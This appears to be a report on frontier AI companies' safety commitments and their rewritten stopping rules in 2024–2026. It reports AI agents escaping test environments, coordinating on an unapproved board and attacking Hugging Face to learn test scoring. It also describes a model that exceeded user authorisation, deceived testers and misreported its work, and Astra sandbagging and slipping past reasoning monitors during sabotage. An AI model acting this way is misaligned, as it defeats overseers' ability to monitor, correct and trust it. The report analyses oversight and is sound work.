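At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk "intolerable", and "not to develop or deploy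 a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to publish the thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

As written, this is the strongest of the five sets of promises because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them, and several have since loosened the stopping rules that the promise depends on.

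Many signatories missed the deadline for publishing their safety policies. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept their promises (*New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). METR later counted 12 companies with published policies, including all the main American developers. By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had still published nothing. One of those three, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026.

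Anthropic published its framework in 2023, so it had already met this part of the Seoul pledge when it signed. Meta and xAI published theirs after signing, so the pledge may have made more difference to them.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, last revised March 2026), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The frameworks scored poorly, and many of their commitments were too vague for an outsider to check. A company could therefore fully meet the Seoul deadline by publishing a framework that committed it to very little.

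### What the scorecards measure

The newest broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It covers safety practices in general, not one set of promises. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a questionnaire sent to nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades.

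| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
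| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Since the previous edition, in December 2025, OpenAI had slipped from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta had risen from D to D+. The reviewers were harshest about existential safety, or how a company plans to keep control of AI much more capable than today's, and called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". They also judged that reassuring messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how the companies did business or what they wanted from legislators.

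Axios reports that four companies did not answer the questionnaire, and those four also got the lowest grades. Not answering may have lowered their grades, or companies that neglect safety may be less likely to answer. Mistral said the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and modify, but Chinese companies that also do this got somewhat better grades.

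Both scorecards are limited because they mostly count what companies disclose. On the rubric that Wang and colleagues used, a company that guards its model weights very well but never mentions it would get no points for weight security, while one that publishes an impressive security policy that its engineers ignore could get all three. The index can correct for some of this because its reviewers also read news reports and can mark a company down for what it does. But an earlier edition also counted leaders' public warnings, so a chief executive could help the company's grade by talking about AI's dangers in interviews.

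The scores show whether a company has made a public case for its conduct. If the burden of proof lies with developers, a low score is still a failing, though a different one from having no precautions.

The scorecards also reflect the views of the people who design them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Someone who considers the danger from superintelligence remote would give existential safety less weight, and the top companies would get better grades. xAI and Mistral would still do badly, because they also got an F for current harms.

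### Which wording outsiders can check

The easiest of these promises to check specified something the public could see and a deadline for it. In February 2025, for example, anyone could look for the frameworks promised in Seoul and count how many were missing.

Promises with vague verbs are nearly impossible to check. In 2023 companies promised to "empower" trust and safety teams and "advance" privacy, so Wang and colleagues had to invent their own standards for both. Only Google and Inflection met the standard for empowerment. The other 14 companies may have neglected their teams, or they may have understood "empower" differently.

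Outsiders can check a numerical promise only if the company defines its terms and publishes accounts. OpenAI did neither for its 20% computing pledge, so the argument about it rests on what former insiders told reporters. When a company decides what triggers its own obligation, as with the risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments, outsiders may never learn whether the obligation applied.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, explaining what it did for each commitment and whether it would have done so anyway. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each, but do not treat the page as proof that the company has kept them.

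However, the easiest promises to check are often the least important. Publishing a document is visible and costs little, but refusing to build a dangerous model is expensive and may happen entirely in private. If governments accept only promises that outsiders can easily verify, they may get many published documents but few commitments to hold back dangerous models.

### The accord and the Paris Call

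On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
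- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them

The accord does not commit the six AI companies that signed it to stop or delay anything, and it creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method.

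A larger gap in the wording is that the auditor must assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A weak control that works as designed would therefore pass. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and none of the four promises requires the company to publish them.

The accord had no deadlines at first. The companies agreed on some after meeting the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the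 companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is looser still. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". Google and Meta did not sign. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). That makes it hard to say what would count as breaking it.

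As of 6 December none of the accord's deadlines had arrived, so there is little evidence of compliance. Some requirements will also be easy to meet. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Illinois now requires safety audits, so a company that appoints an auditor this month may have needed one anyway.

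OpenAI has gone furthest in public. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and presented them as a way of meeting the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls that plausible and welcomes the choice of assessors. But he points out that the agreements give the assessors less access than the embedded evaluators Altman promised in September would have had. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's promise.

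The agreement with Apollo Research goes beyond the accord in one respect, because Apollo will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request cuts just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers how any cuts affect its conclusions.

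## What has happened to the companies' rules for stopping when a model becomes too dangerous?

The Seoul pledge relies on stopping rules in the companies' own safety frameworks, which the companies can rewrite whenever they like. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten theirs, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop.

### From a test result to a decision

The rules in a safety framework are if-then promises. The company tests its models for a dangerous ability and commits to a response if a model crosses the capability threshold.

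OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High threshold, for models that make a known kind of severe harm much more likely, and a Critical threshold, for models that make a new kind possible. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

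OpenAI's staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. A panel of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can order slower checks, such as having human experts attack the model, before it recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, makes the decision. The panel can't block that decision, though the company's board can reverse it.

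If OpenAI rates a model High, it may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it rates a model Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for such a model.

The companies' rules leave a lot to judgement, both in testing for danger and in responding to it. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished. On responses, the blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that "sufficiently" minimizing a risk is enough by definition, whatever the danger, so the phrase sets no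 standard.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, the company publicly promised not to build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon. If a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause.

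Anthropic's promise always had an exception. A footnote in the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in such cases.

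The policy did change what Anthropic built. In May 2025 the company could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, so it switched on its ASL-3 protections. These included stronger security against theft and software that screens users' questions and the model's answers. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop those filters. The blogger thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its aggressive filtering of biology questions came at substantial cost.

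But eight days before it released the model, Anthropic also relaxed the rules by deciding that ASL-3 security need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. It had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not done so in the detail it originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The company's main list of changes did not mention that it had dropped the promise, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did.

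In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 and removed the language about pausing. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises the version in force since July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

| Threshold | What Anthropic will do alone | What it thinks every frontier developer should do |
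|---|---|---|
| A model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise governments on detection | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security that could stop state hackers |
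| A model is trusted with sensitive work and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the model's abilities and behaviour, on monitoring and on the level of risk | Make a strong argument that the model won't do so |
| Models can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that users, thieves, employees and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe |

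In the third row, Anthropic promises only to describe the danger, though it thinks the industry should have to show that the danger is under control. The old policy required Anthropic itself to show this. The company says it still expects to meet the industry standard for misalignment, but it won't guarantee this.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

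### Is it better to drop a promise than to break it?

Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The fuller argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models, so stopping might make the world less safe.

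Anthropic also thinks that some of the old requirements were impossible for a company to meet alone. The research organisation RAND has said that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the best-resourced state hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Staff also had a reason to decide that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

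Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise but came to agree with it. They think Anthropic's best option was to drop it openly and explain why, rather than keep it and fall behind, or keep it and use the exception when the time came. They also value the new public roadmap of safety goals and the new Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain every three to six months why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports cover some models that the public can't use, and they know of no other developer that explains such decisions in a structured way.

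They still object that Anthropic gave up a strong signal that it thought the danger was real, since a pause might have pushed governments to act. They don't expect a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies going ahead to have the same effect. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. And if the only real solution is regulation, they think Anthropic should be pushing for it harder than it has. Other critics are angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

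Honesty is a better defence of Anthropic's announcement than of its decision. Outsiders plan around a company's promises, so a promise it has already decided not to keep is worse than none. But Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would be a mistake in the future, and the old policy already had an exception for that situation. The main practical change is that Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead, whereas the old policy required it to start from strong safeguards and justify lowering them.

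### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first framework three months after Anthropic. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop a model further only if that risk was "high" or lower.

The April 2025 version dropped the lower risk ratings and the requirement to reduce risk to a particular rating, so OpenAI now decides case by case whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. It also removed persuasion from the list of tracked abilities (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that mass manipulation did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle it through its usage rules. Some changes made the framework stronger. The old version had a single sentence on misalignment, while the new one describes several kinds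 of safeguard against a misaligned model, including when only OpenAI's staff are using it.

The most controversial addition lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

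The clause has the same logic as Anthropic's old exception but has more conditions. The last condition still lets a reckless company set the standard, because OpenAI only has to be somewhat more careful than the least careful company. OpenAI did not cite the clause when it released its first Critical model.

Under Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would either put development or release on hold or add other protocols, so it was not committed to stopping. The September 2025 version (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, more sharply and requires an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Google has become more specific about what it looks for, but it still decides for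 itself whether to stop.

After February 2026, OpenAI's text was the stricter one on paper, since it still contained the word "halt". It's unclear how far these rules legally bind the companies. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and meets its legal duties through a separate document. The critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints thezvi reprints, says this document is weaker and has no binding rules on internal deployment. OpenAI (2026) has also published a separate legal framework. The company says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", which suggests it could break some of those rules without breaking the law.

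### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

OpenAI had to apply its rules in the summer of 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that July had been taking a test of their hacking skill in a supposedly isolated environment. METR investigated and found in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluators scored the test. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments at least three times in three weeks, and that OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

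The framework required safeguards against misalignment before any "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for hacking. OpenAI could argue that a test isn't a deployment. If so, the framework didn't require those safeguards during testing, which is when the agents got out. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not been monitoring all the training and testing in which its models could use tools.

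Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was still developing, had no part in the attack. But in early August, OpenAI's tests suggested it might be Critical for hacking. The table compares what OpenAI did next with its rules.

| 2026 | What OpenAI did | What its framework required | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and tightened security | A review of any safeguards that don't work as expected | Yes, and it did more than that |
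| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating; paused work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Yes |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold; promised to "evolve" the framework | Nothing firm, but OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical | The update was late |
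| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new security requirements | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Only if the new requirements count as that standard |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough | A recommendation from the advisory group and a decision by the chief executive | Probably, but outsiders can't check |
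| 3 September | Released Astra and restricted its most advanced hacking abilities | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Debatable |

The Hugging Face attack, not the Critical threshold, caused the two-week pause. The threshold did lead to stricter controls on Astra and to monitoring of all use of it with tools inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and many of its workloads were still on hold on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause had delayed Astra's release by several weeks.

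OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and the larger runs it held back for longer were for future versions of the model. It reported no pause in pretraining. Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

On a strict reading, this broke the rule to "halt further development", because the halt should have covered all of Astra's development from the moment OpenAI knew the model was Critical. OpenAI had published no standard for Critical safeguards before then, and the examples of safeguards in its framework cover only the High level. On a lenient reading, OpenAI kept to the rule, because it didn't know until about 1 September, and by then its new security requirements amounted to the standard. The rule makes the lenient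 reading easy because it requires only that OpenAI specify the safeguards, so the company can end its own halt by writing down a standard and deciding that it is strict enough.

The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. When testers tried to trick it into helping with hacking, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was relying on other filters to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. It also built tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of failures in tests does not prove the model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should weigh the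 results alongside signs that it may know when it is being tested.

OpenAI monitors its models by reading their written reasoning. The least reassuring finding, from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), is that Astra controls this reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes get past the monitors while carrying out sabotage.

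Under OpenAI's framework, if a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the company's case for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI replied that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when told to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. That is a good answer if Astra is aligned, but it doesn't help much if Astra is misaligned, which is the possibility the monitors are there for.

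OpenAI did limit who could use the most dangerous abilities. At first it gave full access only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Other users got a version with stricter safeguards, which OpenAI warned would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

OpenAI also disclosed its suspicion on 7 August, the day after it reached that conclusion and almost four weeks before release. A company trying to avoid its own threshold would have waited for more tests. OpenAI did better here than the loose wording of its framework suggests, but much depended on the judgement of the people in charge that month.

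### Why METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic responded to the August pause by saying that its own guardrails prevent the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. Under its new policy, Anthropic would support such a claim in its Risk Report, which outsiders can check. METR had already reviewed the part of the February report on the risks from automated research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review, so outside review can lead to changes in what the company publishes.

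Anthropic's next report came out in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR published its review of that claim on 20 October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right.

METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Anthropic had also shown METR examples that it left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

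A safety case that relies on models being weak becomes less convincing as they improve, and the models were improving quickly. The August report described an unreleased model. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 had scored 50.3%. The evidence was three months old when METR's review came out.

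The review is still a point in favour of version 3. Under the old policy, outsiders would have had to take Anthropic's word that a model had not crossed a threshold. Here, METR could see material that the public couldn't and published an unflattering opinion of it, though METR could not make Anthropic act on the criticism.

### Anthropic crosses its research threshold

Three weeks later Anthropic reached the threshold in the last row of its table. It had changed the threshold's definition several times. In 2025 there were two levels, one for models that could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In February 2026 the company merged them into one threshold, which it revised in April and again in July.

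In the current version, there are two ways to meet it. Models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" that AI progress is running at twice its normal pace, probably because of automation and in a way that seems likely to speed up further.

Doubling the pace of progress is a higher bar than it sounds. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because they also need computing power and time to run experiments.

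In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share listing that it might soon meet the threshold, but that none of its current models had, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

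Anthropic deserves some credit for deciding that it had reached the threshold before it had proof, as the word "expect" allowed. In July it had narrowed the definition to exclude AI tools that only offset a slowdown from other causes, and it could have used that change to argue that it was still below the threshold. It announced the decision in a document for investors, though it had obvious legal reasons to tell them.

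Meeting the threshold committed Anthropic to the measures in the middle column of its table, none of which requires it to slow down. Most were already goals on its safety roadmap. Anthropic must work on "moonshot" security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for threats from employees or models. It must also assess its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding ways around its own safeguards, and have at least one independent expert review its Risk Reports.

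The promise to delay probably does not apply either. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, but OpenAI had released Astra two months earlier. Anthropic also could not easily show that every competitor had strong safeguards, given METR's doubts about Anthropic's own. Both conditions are so strict that neither is likely to hold in a close race.

The policy Anthropic dropped in February would have required more. At the lower of its two research levels, the company had promised an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, it was supposed to pause, unless it used the exception for reckless rivals. In 2026, Anthropic recommends the same kind of affirmative case to the industry.

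thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version of the same filing as saying that Anthropic will not slow down alone, and that its core business plan is to have AI speed up the development of better AI. On that reading, the ability that set off the threshold is also what the company is telling investors it must achieve to keep up with its rivals.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said on 5 November that within weeks the company would publish new safety measures and its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The company also told investors that it did not expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. It is considering another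 change to the policy to keep people in control of that work. This would be the sixth version to take effect since February.

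## Has any company delayed, withheld or slowed its work because of the danger?

Anthropic had already decided to delay its next big training run when it met its research threshold in November 2026, though its rules did not require it to slow down. Delays like this are some of the best evidence of whether a developer acts on its warnings, because they are voluntary and can be expensive.

OpenAI's August pause was one such case, and there were at least four more in 2026, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. For each, we can ask what the company gave up, whether danger was its reason, whether it would have done the same anyway, and whether outsiders can check.

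### The model Anthropic held back

Anthropic says its biggest sacrifice was keeping its model Mythos off the market for about four months. Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog that is scathing about Anthropic, relays the post without disputing that the hold happened.

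The best American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a four-month wait can use up a lead like that. Customers who would have switched to Anthropic for the strongest model may have stayed with a rival.

Anthropic seems to have withheld Mythos because of the danger. In April it called the model too dangerous for the public, while withholding it was still costing the company sales. An unauthorised group got access to the model on the day of the announcement. That supports Anthropic's worry about who might use Mythos, but it also shows that people can get access to a model that isn't on the market.

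How long Anthropic held the model back because of the danger is less certain. Companies usually need time after training to test a model and prepare to serve customers, so some of the delay before April would probably have happened anyway. From April, it was public knowledge that Anthropic had a model it wasn't selling to the public, but the February date rests on a post Amodei wrote months later, when he was defending the company's record.

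### Two stops at OpenAI

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August under new security requirements. Less than a month later, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

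Developers need this kind of training to make agents useful, so each day of the halt set back OpenAI's work. How much depends on how long the halt lasted, and only OpenAI can see when its runs stop and start. The reason for the halt is clearer, since OpenAI stopped the kind of training in which its agents had been misbehaving. It may also have wanted to avoid another scandal, having already disclosed that its agents had entered government websites and other systems without permission. The halt came so soon after the restart that it suggests the August requirements had not fixed the problem.

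On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

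NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons for the decision. She said the model gave up less readily on hard tasks, but didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised or tell them clearly what it had done. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in tests, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that was unsafe.

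OpenAI gave up a product that was weeks from release, but it did not lose a generation of models. It had launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models, Sol and Luna, that same month, so it still had new models to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

It's hard to say whether OpenAI would have cancelled the model anyway. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both misaligned and a bad product, and business customers might have complained within days. But AI companies often release models with known flaws and improve them later, and this one was better at finishing difficult work, which customers pay for.

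Outsiders can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra never came out, and a named executive explained why, but less is known about the evidence behind that explanation. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal notes that the Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. Cancelling a launch also doesn't show that a company stopped using the model internally.

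### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

On 12 September, between OpenAI's August pause and its September stops, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that more capable agents could repeat the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

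Amodei had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because nobody knew how to use the extra time. Researchers could learn little about deception or hacking from models too weak to do either. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of this work before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

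His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer brings in a team of them to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
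3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The leaders of rival companies responded within hours of the essay's publication at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. At 11 a.m. Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis said that the details needed work but the direction was correct. According to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the idea was already popular among staff at these companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the open letter that employees signed that summer.

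The only binding step was the first, which was to let in outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to it unilaterally, and no other company was bound that day. Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Four rival companies had endorsed a slower pace, but outside evaluation doesn't slow development by itself.

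There is a good argument for starting there, because a company that agrees to slow down needs to know its rivals are doing so too, and evaluators inside each company could tell it. Amodei called the step the key to verifying any promise about pace. But the companies did not have to wait for the later steps before slowing down. Altman said OpenAI didn't need new laws or an antitrust exemption before it addressed safety. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said if they didn't, the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt.

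The one to two years Amodei hoped for would also be hard to get from the first two steps. He wrote that if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead, and he later put that lead at 6 to 12 months at most. By his own figures, then, democracies could gain only about half the time he wanted, and doing so would use up their entire lead. The rest would require the third step, an agreement with China, which he considered the hardest.

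### What Anthropic did next

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He proposed five principles for AI legislation and said that Anthropic had started to follow them voluntarily. He still thought a full pause was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits were large, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

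The main actions were:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.
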